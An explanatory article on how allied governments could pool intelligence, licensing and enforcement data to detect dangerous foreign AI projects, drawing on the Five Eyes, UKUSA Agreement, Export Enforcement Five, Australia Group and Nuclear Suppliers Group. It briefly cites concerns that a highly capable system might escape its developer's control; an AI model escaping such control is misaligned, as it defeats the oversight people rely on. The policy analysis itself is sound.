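# Allied intelligence sharing for AI counterproliferation

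## What would allies pool about an AI project, and why would they need each other?

In allied intelligence sharing for AI counterproliferation, friendly governments would exchange secret or official information to find, obstruct or stop a dangerous AI project in another country. The practice grew up around nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and four existing arrangements could serve as models for extending it to AI. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Australia Group coordinates export controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group does the same for nuclear goods. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, states help one another stop suspect shipments.

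Governments would need each other because an AI project can spread over several countries. Its processors may pass through a port in one country, its money may move through banks in another, and its electricity may come from a third. Each government sees mainly what crosses its own territory or what its own spies and antennas pick up. Even large intelligence services misjudge foreign progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Chinese and Japanese models narrowed the gap with the most dangerous American ones faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

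### Counterproliferation and its neighbours

Counterproliferation means finding, obstructing or stopping another party's effort to acquire a dangerous capability. The term comes from American defence policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy* (2025), the Pentagon has used it since the 1990s for efforts to disrupt, pre-empt or respond to the acquisition or use of weapons of mass destruction. The tools include intelligence collection, cyber operations, the seizure of cargo and, in extreme cases, military force, as in the American strikes on three Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Nonproliferation means setting general rules to prevent the spread of such capabilities, through treaties, international organisations, sanctions and export controls.

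The border between nonproliferation and counterproliferation is blurred. In *Nonproliferation with Attitude*, a speech he gave as the US assistant secretary of state in charge of the subject, Ford (2018) conceded that no official definition exists. He treated counterproliferation as the more aggressive part of nonproliferation, going after particular transfers and the brokers, shippers and financiers behind them, while the traditional work builds barriers. The American military had already given up the distinction in 2014, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised *Joint Publication 3-40* and dropped the old division of the field into nonproliferation, counterproliferation and dealing with the consequences of an attack.

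The distinction is still useful for AI because it clarifies what the intelligence is for. Requiring every buyer of advanced chips to have a licence takes no secret intelligence, but stopping a particular buyer requires knowing who they are, which they have usually tried to hide.

Allies also share AI itself, which is separate from sharing intelligence about AI projects. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) examines how the United States and its partners might modernise their joint defence research to share AI. A country could be an excellent partner in building military software but have no intelligence to offer about a hidden data centre abroad.

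### What counts as a project of concern

A project of concern is an AI development effort that one or more governments think should be watched or stopped. There is no agreed definition, and two of the more detailed proposals start from nearly opposite premises.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the forbidden project by its size. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the compute, or computing power, used to train a model. The draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and writers on the subject use it as a unit of computing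 capacity. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is low enough to catch ordinary commercial work in several countries. The United States and China would lead the coalition together, and each would report what it knew to a common technical body.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) worry about what the worst governments and individuals might do with the most advanced models, including models built in ways that no Western company has tried. They also worry that a highly capable system might escape its developer's control. They propose a coalition of America and its friends. A large Chinese training run would therefore be a target for intelligence collection under their plan, whereas the draft treaty would make it subject to joint inspection.

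A rival state's frontier programme, meaning its effort to build the most capable systems, may be neither illegal nor secret. The natural partners against it are states that share the rivalry. Capability alone doesn't identify such a programme, because the Japanese models in the Axios report would also qualify, and Japan is an American ally. A covert programme that breaks an agreement is easier to define, because the agreement sets the standard, but every party to the agreement, including rivals, then has a claim to the evidence. Against a small private or criminal group, the most useful partner is probably the country where the group is based, whatever its politics, along with that country's police and banks. If a developer is losing control of its own system, the earliest signs are inside the company, so the government best placed to warn the others may be a close ally with a strong commercial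 reason to keep quiet.

Neither way of drawing the line is satisfactory. Inspectors can check a numerical threshold, but it becomes outdated because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms make a model of any given training size more capable every year. A definition based on hostile intent avoids that problem but leaves allies to argue over each case, and they will not all have the same enemies.

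### The traces an AI project leaves

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has the fullest list of the evidence national intelligence services could collect about an AI project without the target's consent.

Construction is the most visible sign of an AI project. Satellites can photograph new data centres, chip factories and power lines, and infrared sensors can pick out a building that stays in a narrow temperature range day and night because its machines run constantly. Other sensors can detect digging underground. But analysts can hardly distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one using imagery, and sometimes cannot distinguish a data centre from a factory.

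Electricity is harder to do without. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a utility would notice. A determined state could still generate that much power in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts. Smaller sites are hard to pick out because there are so many like them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of roughly 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. The work chips do per watt was also growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

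Chip orders leave records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that customs offices look for a surge in chip imports beyond what a region's known facilities could use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre parts. A buyer can avoid appearing in customs data by using older or domestically made chips. Large projects are also expensive, and banks can flag unusual purchases, though shell companies make the spending harder to trace.

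A project that rents its computing from a cloud company doesn't have to construct a building or import anything, so the remaining evidence is the provider's record of how many chips each customer used and for how long. Thousands of chips running together for many days suggest that someone is training a large model, but Scher and Thiergart rate this sign as a poor way to detect a state's project, because a state could split the job into pieces that look innocent.

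Of the traces an AI project leaves, its people depend least on hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips, so a group of them leaving their jobs at the same time may be a sign of a new project. Recruited agents and disgruntled employees may report what goes on inside a project, and neighbours may report unusual lorry traffic. Signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, can target developers, data centres and chip makers directly.

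Estimates differ on how small a project these methods could find. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verification system could rely mainly on hunting for secret data centres, except perhaps for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, and would rather track chips from the factory onwards. A year later, Scher and colleagues were more optimistic. They think 100,000 chips would be easy to find and 10,000 probably not much harder, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Both papers offer judgements rather than test results, and both assume that a dangerous project needs many chips. If that stops being true, most of the physical evidence loses its value.

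### Three harmless fragments

Pooling could help allies spot an AI project when each of them sees only an unremarkable part of it. Suppose that a trading state's export office has licensed the sale of 8,000 H100s in five lots, to five companies that say they render films. No lot is unusual on its own. In a second state, which has cheap hydropower, the energy regulator has approved a 12-megawatt connection for a disused paper mill. The new tenant says it will mine cryptocurrency, which is a common use for old mills. In a third state, a banking centre, the signals intelligence service has overheard a recruiter arranging unusually high salaries for nine engineers at an unknown holding company. All nine have experience of training large models, but start-ups are often secretive, so the service files the report without following it up.

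Comparing the files reveals that all five film companies use the same freight agent, which delivers to the mill, and that the holding company that pays the engineers also pays the mill's rent. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, 8,000 chips would draw a little over 10 megawatts, which fits the new connection.

The mill is alarming because of how much computation it could perform. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, on optimistic assumptions about efficiency. The mill has 500 times as many chips and could do the same in about a day and a half. In a month it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024.

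None of this proves wrongdoing. The tenant may be a secretive but lawful company, and the combined file is only a reason to investigate further. The fragments are connected by a few routine details, such as the name of a freight agent, a delivery address, and the account that pays the rent, so a partner who summarizes a report without them shares very little.

Ford described one such case, that of the *Jin Hye*, a ship photographed in December 2017 while transferring cargo to another vessel in the East China Sea. The images reached Washington through an international information-sharing network. American analysts then identified the second ship, which carried a false name and false registration numbers, as the North Korean *Chon Ma San*, and the finding led to United Nations sanctions on both vessels. The account comes from an official whose bureau took part, and Ford admitted that most cases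 stay secret, so this success is weak evidence of how often the method works.

### Four kinds of information

The three governments in the invented case hold different kinds of information. Raw intelligence is material that no one has yet assessed, such as the recording of the recruiter or a satellite picture. A finished assessment is an analyst's judgement based on many such items. Police, customs officers and financial-crime units hold investigative information, which they may have to defend in court. Licensing data consists of export applications, buyers' declared uses, refusals, and the results of checks on buyers. In the American Blue Lantern programme, for instance, the State Department checks arms sales before it grants a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive. Wasil and colleagues propose something similar for AI hardware.

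Each kind of information tends to have its own channel. Intelligence services exchange raw reports with trusted counterparts, assessments can be shared more widely and reach ministers, investigators deal with other investigators, and licensing offices meet in the export-control groups. American rules reflect this division. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, does not apply to purely law-enforcement investigations. It has separate provisions for finished products that draw on all sources and for unevaluated threat reports.

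In the invented case, then, an arrangement among intelligence services alone would cover the recruiter's call but miss the chip sales and the power connection. Those are hardly secret, but the records are held by offices whose staff may never have spoken to an intelligence officer.

### Originator control and tear-line reports

Under originator control, also called the third-party rule, the recipient of shared intelligence may not use it or pass it on without the consent of the service that supplied it. Scher and colleagues note that this can prevent the recipient from sharing the intelligence even with its own oversight bodies.

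The American rules, set out in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, require recipients to get permission before they circulate controlled material further or take any investigative, operational or legal action based on it. An analysis that incorporates the material is subject to the same limits and can go only to readers whom the originator has already cleared.

Suppose the banking state gives the trading state the name of the holding company. The trading state's intelligence service recognises the freight agent and wants customs to hold the last lot of chips. It must first ask the banking state for permission, and ask again before telling the hydropower state, where the mill stands. American agencies generally have up to seven days to answer such requests from one another, or 24 hours if the matter is urgent. Those deadlines do not bind a foreign service, and once the chips are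 running, a week is several times longer than the training run that the draft treaty would forbid.

There is a good case for the rule, because only the originator knows what damage exposure would do, and without the promise of control it might share nothing. But to decide whether to consent, the originator has to judge how useful its fragment is to someone who holds another piece, and it cannot know that.

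A tear-line report eases the problem by giving the substance of a secret report without its origin. The full report in the banking state might say that an intercepted call between a named recruiter and the holding company's finance director revealed that the company was hiring nine engineers for the mill. The tear-line would say that the company is hiring engineers with experience of large AI models for a site in the hydropower state. It would omit the call, the speakers and the number nine, which perhaps only two people knew. The writer may be vague but not misleading, because ODNI requires the facts and judgements in a tear-line to remain consistent with the original.

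Tear-lines also have limits. American writers may leave out anything a foreign government supplied under restrictions, so an ally's contribution to a joint report can be lost in the version meant for wider use. According to a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American system often bars all foreign readers by default, even when a report involves no highly sensitive source. In the invented case, the hardest choice would be whether to include the holding company's name. If only the recruiter's circle knew the name, printing it could expose the intercept, but without it the hydropower state could not connect the report to the tenant of its mill.

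## How do the Five Eyes share secrets, and what have they done on AI?

The Five Eyes share intelligence before anyone asks, which reduces the delay that originator control causes. Under the alliance's founding rules, the signals intelligence services routinely send one another nearly everything they intercept, and the recipient looks for connections. Those rules began as an agreement between two countries about one kind of intelligence, which limits their use against a foreign AI project.

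### The UKUSA Agreement of 1946

The United States and Britain signed the agreement on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime work on intercepted communications. Their signals intelligence services, now the American National Security Agency (NSA) and the British Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), published it and many related papers in June 2010. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) described the agreement as still the foundation of their cooperation. The text is on NSA's website, and the National Archives in Kew opened its copy, *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946), to readers in June 2010.

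The rules in force today are harder to obtain. The campaign group Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued American agencies for them in 2017. When the first papers arrived, Privacy International reported in *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* that it still had not seen the current agreement. The published papers only show how the founders designed the exchange, and some rules may have changed since.

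Two versions of the text show that the agreement's design changed little in its first decade. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) is the draft that both sides' representatives approved four months before the signing. The London Signals Intelligence Board's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) is filed with an October 1956 redraft, whose drafters kept changes to a minimum. The boards represented the American and British governments in these matters.

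Both versions list six products for exchange:

- intercepted messages, which the drafters called traffic
- captured or purchased communications documents and equipment
- traffic analysis, which works out who is talking to whom without reading the messages
- cryptanalysis, or codebreaking
- decrypted and translated texts
- information about how foreign communications are organised and run

The list starts with raw material, so a partner can look for things the first analyst thought unimportant, such as a passing mention of the freight agent in the invented paper mill case.

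The exchange covers "foreign communications", defined broadly to include those of governments, armed forces, political factions and anyone acting for them. The 1956 redraft adds messages from a foreign country's nationals that may contain information of value, which would presumably cover engineers at a private AI company. The definition leaves out the United States and the Commonwealth. The 1945 draft only keeps the partners' own communications out of the exchange. It contains no promise not to spy on one another, although AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described the agreement that way. If an American developer were losing control of an AI system, Britain would have no claim under these clauses to American intercepts about it.

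### Exceptions and outsiders

The agreement presumes full exchange, and both parties commit to keeping exceptions to the absolute minimum. A party may withhold a product, such as a set of decrypted messages, only if it asks to and the other party agrees. It may decide alone to withhold a method or technique if its "special interests" require it, but it must notify the other party and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance.

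A partner should therefore at least know that something is missing. But the withholding party judges for itself whether its description is good enough, and the agreement gives no one else the job of reviewing that judgment. The appendices filed with *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) also protect sources by not requiring either party to reveal where or how it collected raw traffic. A service that had got into a foreign AI laboratory's network could share the messages it found there without revealing how it got in.

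The rules on third parties are much stricter. Under the 1945 draft, neither side may reveal the agreement's existence to a third party, and each needs the other's consent before dealing with one on communications intelligence. It may then use any channels it likes without naming them, but it must share the results. The redraft allows disclosure of the agreement if both parties consent. If Washington wanted to work with a chip-making country outside the alliance on intercepts about a suspicious buyer, it would need London's approval first and would have to share the results with London.

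Another clause could cause trouble in an AI case. Neither party may give communications intelligence to anyone who will exploit it commercially unless it first notifies the other and gets its consent. The 1946 regulations also bar passing it to any office or person from whom it might reasonably be expected to reach a commercial competitor. The founders may have feared that one country's firms would profit from the other's codebreaking. But a cloud provider or chip seller may be the only company able to check whether a suspect is its customer, and it may also compete with the suspect or sell to the suspect's rivals. If similar rules still apply, officials would have to ask the company for help without telling it much.

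No article of the agreement obliges the parties to act on what they learn, separately or together. The agreement covers only communications intelligence, and either side may end it by giving notice. The security regulations discourage action. In peacetime, protecting the source is a "paramount consideration" in any decision to use the intelligence. In war, the user should, where practicable, first send out reconnaissance or arrange some other deception, so that the enemy has another explanation for the attack. Customs officers might similarly inspect every container on the dock to intercept the last shipment of chips bound for the mill. That would take time and staff, and it would work only if the suspect believed such inspections were normal.

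### How two became five

Canada, Australia and New Zealand had a status between party and third party to the 1946 agreement. The 1945 draft set out the terms for these Dominions, as the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth were then known. The London board would keep the Americans informed of its arrangements with the Dominions. The Americans would deal with Australia and New Zealand only through London or with its approval, but could deal with Canada after hearing London's views. Any Dominion service that took part had to accept the clauses on third parties, security and commercial use.

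Canada was already impatient for more. Minutes of the American board, by then called USCIB, record a discussion with a Canadian representative named Crean about his country's September 1946 request to be free to ask American centres for decrypted material. Canada had recently asked London for translations of French diplomatic messages and was receiving them. When asked, Crean said Canada could send the Americans all its own material without a formal agreement. The French example also shows that a friendly country outside the group could have its diplomatic messages read and shared.

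NSA says the UKUSA Agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* traces the working relations behind it to the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy built separate ties with the British and the Dominions. An appendix on the Commonwealth in the London Signals Intelligence Board's file already names the three countries as the only collaborating Commonwealth members. All three had formally assured London that they would obey the agreement's restrictions, and London made continued cooperation conditional on their following its signals intelligence handbook.

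The Commonwealth services did not receive everything that London and Washington gave each other. Under the same appendix, neither founder could pass on an item from the other without its consent, unless they had agreed otherwise. Technical material went to a Commonwealth service only if GCHQ or NSA judged it relevant to that service's work. This graded form of originator control let the founders bring in partners with useful listening posts without immediately trusting them with the whole archive. Allies sharing intelligence on AI could treat newcomers the same way, although a country that receives only what others think relevant is less likely to notice a connection they have missed.

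The most unusual arrangement was the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne. It was under the Australian Department of Defence, but its staff came from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and GCHQ controlled it on technical matters. NSA exchanged raw and finished material with it directly on agreed tasks. These exchanges were supposed to be complete, but in special circumstances each agency could withhold material at its discretion, whereas London and Washington needed each other's agreement to withhold a product.

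### What makes the exchange work

Sending everything to a partner is useful only if the partner can read it, protect it and avoid repeating the work. The appendices cover these practical matters at much greater length than the agreement itself, and were probably harder to work out.

The partners divided collection loosely. *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British COMINT Agreement* shows that they became more cautious between 1946 and 1948. In 1946 they wanted "all possible division of labour" and a gradual integration of their efforts. Two years later they ruled out any formal and fixed allocation of tasks, because it could stop an agency from shifting its effort when its own government's needs changed. They agreed instead on informal allocations that either side could change, sometimes without warning.

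When the agencies divided tasks informally, the one that took on a task had to send its partner the results, by radio if the partner wished, and tell the partner as soon as possible if it was forced to give the task up. An agency that handed over a task would try to keep intercepting any signals that only it could pick up. Allies watching AI projects could also leave gaps without realising it. If one of them took responsibility for a region's data centres and then moved its analysts to a war, the others might assume for months that it was still watching.

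The 1946 appendices provided for common standards, including shared names for foreign cipher systems and shared technical terms. If the two sides had not agreed on the English for a foreign word, the translator had to put the original beside it in brackets or in a footnote. Each side also sent its security regulations to the other before issuing them, so that both would interpret the common principles in the same way. Allies have no such shared vocabulary for AI, so two services could interpret a report of "a large training run" very differently.

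Each government cleared its own people under common rules. Before officials could receive communications intelligence, they had to pass special security enquiries and undergo "indoctrination", a briefing on the source and the duty to protect it. Each country kept lists of the people it had indoctrinated and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were. By 1948 the rules also barred anyone who had seen the most sensitive intelligence from taking an assignment that risked capture or foreign questioning for a year afterwards. That restriction would be awkward for AI, because many of the people who can judge a foreign project work for companies, travel widely and change employers often.

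Staff worked inside each other's organisations. Each country posted a senior liaison officer to the other, and the 1956 redraft gives liaison officers normally unrestricted access to the parts of the partner's agencies that produce communications intelligence, except where they hold material that is not for exchange. The agencies could also lend each other specialists. A liaison officer who sits near the analysts can ask what a strange report means before it becomes a formal request, and can notice when two offices are working on the same target. A new coalition could not copy the Five Eyes simply by signing the same text, partly because a treaty clause cannot replace this contact between staff.

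Each party was to send its raw traffic, finished products and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". But in 1946 the partners admitted that their communications links were not good enough for the integration they wanted, and they called the courier routes across the Atlantic unsatisfactory. They also allowed for a review if the exchange took up too many of their staff. Capacity has grown greatly since then, but so has the volume of messages, and a partner that receives everything still has to decide what to read.

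The agreement also allows the agencies to exchange "collateral material", meaning other information that helps them collect or produce communications intelligence. It gives no government a right to another's licensing records, so the five governments would need another channel to learn about the film companies and their chips.

### The Export Enforcement Five

The same five governments have had such a channel since June 2023. The Export Enforcement Five, or E5, brings together the agencies that enforce their export controls to stop sensitive goods from reaching Russia through intermediaries. Its American member is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. A customs officer or export investigator can therefore share information with foreign counterparts without going through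 the signals intelligence agencies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *‘Export Enforcement Five’ Governments Reaffirm Commitment to Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2024) describes the group's first fifteen months. The members exchange investigative information, identify companies and people who have broken their coordinated controls, and take enforcement action together. They also work with industry to protect supply chains for the items that Russia most needs for its war. In September 2023 they issued their first joint guidance to exporters on how Russia evades the controls. A year later, at their second annual conference, they promised to share more information, give companies more guidance and conduct more joint investigations.

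The bureau credits the group with detentions, seizures and investigations that kept goods from the Russian military. It gives no totals, names no cases and does not estimate how many shipments got through, so its announcement shows that the members acted together but not how much difference they made. The bureau also has an incentive to present its own partnership favourably.

The same methods would apply to AI chips, since chip smugglers could use front companies, false end uses and freight agents much as Russia's suppliers do. But the September 2024 announcement mentions no work on AI chips. It deals only with Russia, apart from a remark that the cooperation has laid the foundation for enforcing export controls more broadly. It is unclear whether the group has since worked on chips, though doing so would require no new kind of cooperation.

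Joining this channel to the signals intelligence channel would be harder. Investigators may have to explain in court why they searched a shipment, while the agencies that intercept communications want to keep the interception secret. Under the 1946 regulations, an official without clearance could receive communications intelligence only for essential operational reasons. It had to come in an early form of tear-line report, which left out the names, times and positions that an export investigator often needs.

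### What the five have done about AI

The alliance's public work on AI in 2026 has focused on the misuse and security of AI models. In June the five countries' cyber security agencies warned in a three-page statement that frontier models would transform attack and defence in computer networks within months. According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026), the statement contained few details and mostly repeated standard advice, such as fixing faulty software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need a connection. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner.

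The statement warns owners of computer systems about what attackers may soon be able to do with AI, whoever built the model, and advises them on how to respond. A counterproliferation warning would identify a developer or a shipment and go to a government that could intervene. Both warnings could draw on some of the same intelligence, since an intelligence service that sees a new kind of attack may want to know which model made it possible, but Reuters reports no joint effort to trace foreign projects.

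Two months later, the five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), comes closer to the subject. The ministers "discussed" the implications of AI models for national security and public safety, and which model characteristics might call for more government scrutiny. They also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis.

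The ministers did not announce a list of characteristics, a threshold or a commitment to tell one another about models with those characteristics. They were more definite about other subjects in the same communiqué. On terrorism, they agreed on a range of actions, including joint assessments of emerging threats. On online fraud, they reported that their countries were sharing information and concentrating on the scam centres that did the most harm. The passage on AI contains nothing comparable. A common view of which models deserve scrutiny would still be valuable, because it could become the shared definition that allies lack, but in August the ministers had only discussed it.

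Their firmer commitment on AI was to work with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. Reuters had reported in June that Anthropic, an American AI company, disabled a version of its Mythos model after the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign access. An ally that cannot test the most capable American models will find it harder to judge how dangerous a foreign model of similar ability would be.

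Two bills in the US Congress, the Five AIs Acts of 2023 and 2024, concerned joint development of AI rather than intelligence sharing about it. The 2023 bill would have had the secretary of defense set up a working group to coordinate an AI initiative among the five countries. Developing tools together might give analysts better software and more contact with one another, but it would not require any of them to report a suspicious project abroad.

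Neither the June statement, as Reuters described it, nor the August communiqué discloses any collection on foreign AI projects. That is weak evidence about what the agencies are doing, because the five would be unlikely to reveal in a ministerial communiqué that they were already pooling intercepts about a foreign laboratory. The 1946 regulations set no time limit on the duty to protect communications intelligence, and the two governments waited 64 years to publish the agreement itself.

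## What do the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell their members?

Members of the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly tell one another which exports they have refused. A government that turns down a sale sends the others a denial notice, and they agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Both groups have many more members than the Five Eyes, and they exchange the licensing information that the UKUSA Agreement leaves out. But a government issues a denial notice only when it refuses a licence application.

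### Two groups without a treaty

India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published export guidelines in 1978. The group was then inactive until 1991, according to its own history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, circulates the group's documents, including this one.

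Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq had got around export controls by buying unlisted industrial goods and using them to make nuclear equipment that was on the list. In 1992 the members extended their controls to dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and began to exchange denial notices. Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime*, drawing on newly released archives, that the group was incomplete until then.

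Iraq also prompted the creation of the Australia Group. In early 1984, a United Nations investigation found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had obtained ingredients and equipment from several Western states, according to Brockmann and Héau in *The multilateral export control regimes*. Australia brought supplier countries together the following year and still chairs the group and houses its small secretariat.

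The Australia Group has 42 member countries plus the European Union. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including Russia and China, which are not in the Australia Group. India is in the Australia Group but not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to an Indian nuclear test.

Both groups decide by consensus, and neither has a binding treaty of its own. Each government decides on export licences under its own law, so a member that ignores the others risks only their protests. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to the Tarapur reactors in India, although 32 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had declared a month earlier that this would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia relied on a safety exemption. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes the case and remains the most detailed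 public evidence here on how the groups perform.

### One refused export

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a reaction vessel to a pesticide company abroad. The vessel is on the Australia Group's control list because it could also be used in a chemical weapons programme, so the manufacturer must apply to its government for a licence.

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) list what licensing officials should consider, including whether the vessel suits the stated use, what part any broker plays, whether a government has refused the buyer before, and whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases. The rules for nuclear dual-use items in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) are similar, but officials should also get a statement from the end user of what the item is for and where it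 will be used, and an assurance that it will not be used in any nuclear explosive activity.

The officials alone decide whether to grant the licence, and they refuse it if they see a significant risk of diversion. They may draw on any persuasive information, including secret intelligence.

The government then notifies the group. Neither group's published guidelines list what a denial notice must contain, but the other members could hardly use one that left out the item, its specifications, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the refusing government or the date. They do not need to know why the government was suspicious, so it can share its suspicion without revealing the source, as it would in a tear-line report.

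The pesticide company now tries a manufacturer in a second member country. Under the no-undercut rule, officials there must consult the first government before licensing an "essentially identical" export. For equipment, the Australia Group defines this as an item with the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. The second government may still approve the sale after consulting. The consultation is probably more useful than the notice, because the first government can explain its suspicions to one partner instead of more than forty.

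The pesticide company could avoid the consultation requirement by ordering through a new front company, because the rule applies only to the same consignee. An alert official might still request a consultation.

The duty to consult ends when the notice expires or the first government rescinds it. The Australia Group's guidelines don't state how long a notice lasts or how a government renews it. Nuclear Suppliers Group notices also have a limited life. That group's guidelines for specially designed nuclear items, which the IAEA also publishes, call for restraint in sensitive exports to a country if more than one member has an active notice against organisations there. Refusals by two members can therefore affect a whole country's purchases. The Australia Group's guidelines have no such provision.

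Both groups also expect members to have a catch-all control, which is a power to require a licence for unlisted goods when their end use is suspect. The Australia Group made this compulsory in 2002, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted it in 2004. If the pesticide company orders an ordinary, unlisted pump and officials suspect a weapons programme, they can require the exporter to apply for a licence and then refuse it. But the Australia Group exempts catch-all refusals from the no-undercut rule, so a partner may sell the company the same pump without consulting anyone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines contain no such exemption, but they only encourage members to share catch-all refusals, so a partner may not know there is a refusal to consult about.

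### Meetings and a database

A denial notice describes only one attempted purchase, so to see a pattern, officials have to compare many notices, along with cases that never reached a licensing office. The Nuclear Suppliers Group holds an Information Exchange Meeting for this purpose before each annual plenary. Its licensing and enforcement experts meet separately and report through the chair of that meeting. At the Australia Group's plenary in Paris in June 2026, licensing and enforcement experts exchanged case studies and discussed how to control technology that leaves a country without a physical shipment.

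Brockmann and Héau write that licensing officials and technical experts meet enforcement and intelligence officers at the groups' meetings, where members discuss attempts at illicit buying. Members therefore probably share some secret information, but the meetings are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much. Neither group's published rules contain anything like the Five Eyes' commitment to share raw intelligence without being asked.

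The Nuclear Suppliers Group also has an electronic information system, which the United States runs. GAO watched American officials search it for countries that were trying one supplier after another, and the officials needed only minutes to find the documents the auditors wanted. The same department took six months to produce equivalent documents from the Australia Group, because staff had to search drawers of paper files. Nuclear Suppliers Group notices took an average of two days to reach members after the group received them, while the Australia Group delivered its notices on paper once a week. These figures date from 2002, and the Australia Group may well have modernised since.

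### Missing and late notices

The US auditors also found that between 1996 and 2002 their own government refused 27 licences to export goods on the Australia Group's list, to buyers in countries such as China, India and Syria, and reported none of the refusals to the group. Fifteen involved chemicals that could be ingredients for toxic agents. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report the refusals because the reasons for them had nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons. The group's secretariat disagreed, since members need to know about a refusal whatever the reason.

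In each of the four main export-control groups (the other two cover missiles and conventional arms), between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Three countries had sent 66 per cent of the 951 refusal notices across the four groups. Some of the members that reported none may have had few applications to refuse. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, discouraged exporters from applying when a refusal was likely. This saves paperwork, but it leaves no refusal to report, so the buyer can try elsewhere without other members having been warned.

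Members' unequal access to intelligence may also be part of the explanation, although GAO did not test this. A licensing office that knows nothing about a buyer will tend to approve a sale that a better-informed office would refuse. If this is happening, the notices mostly reflect the suspicions of a few well-informed governments, and a country whose companies have no notices against them may only have escaped those governments' attention.

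Delay was another problem. American officials waited until an exporter had finished or abandoned an appeal before reporting a refusal. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, some members dated a notice from the day of the refusal and others from the day they sent it, so nobody could calculate how late the notices were. The chair of one of the four groups told GAO that even a month's delay gave a country more than enough time to look for another supplier.

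Neither group collected information on approved exports, so no one could check whether a member had broken the no-undercut rule by approving a sale that another had refused. A State Department official said the groups were "self-policing" and relied on trust. The department also maintained that GAO had found no shortcomings that mattered for nonproliferation, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's account of Tarapur. GAO credited the groups with making weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but could not separate their effect from that of other policies.

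### Russia and China in the room

Denial notices in the Nuclear Suppliers Group go to all members, including Russia and China. If a European government blocks the sale of a machine tool to a Chinese institute because of an intercepted call, its notice could alert Beijing that the institute is under suspicion. The government could keep the notice brief and share the details privately with allies, or raise the matter in a smaller group. No published record shows how often members do this.

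Indirect evidence suggests that Russia's presence limits what members can do together. One government told GAO that consensus was easier in the Australia Group because Russia was not in it. Russia had opposed fuller denial notices and other changes in the groups it belonged to. In 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that Russia was vetoing new entries on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two other groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members could not agree on a public statement after their 2022 or 2023 plenaries. By contrast, the Australia Group (2026) named Russia, Iran and North Korea in its June plenary statement as countries whose weapons activities worried its members.

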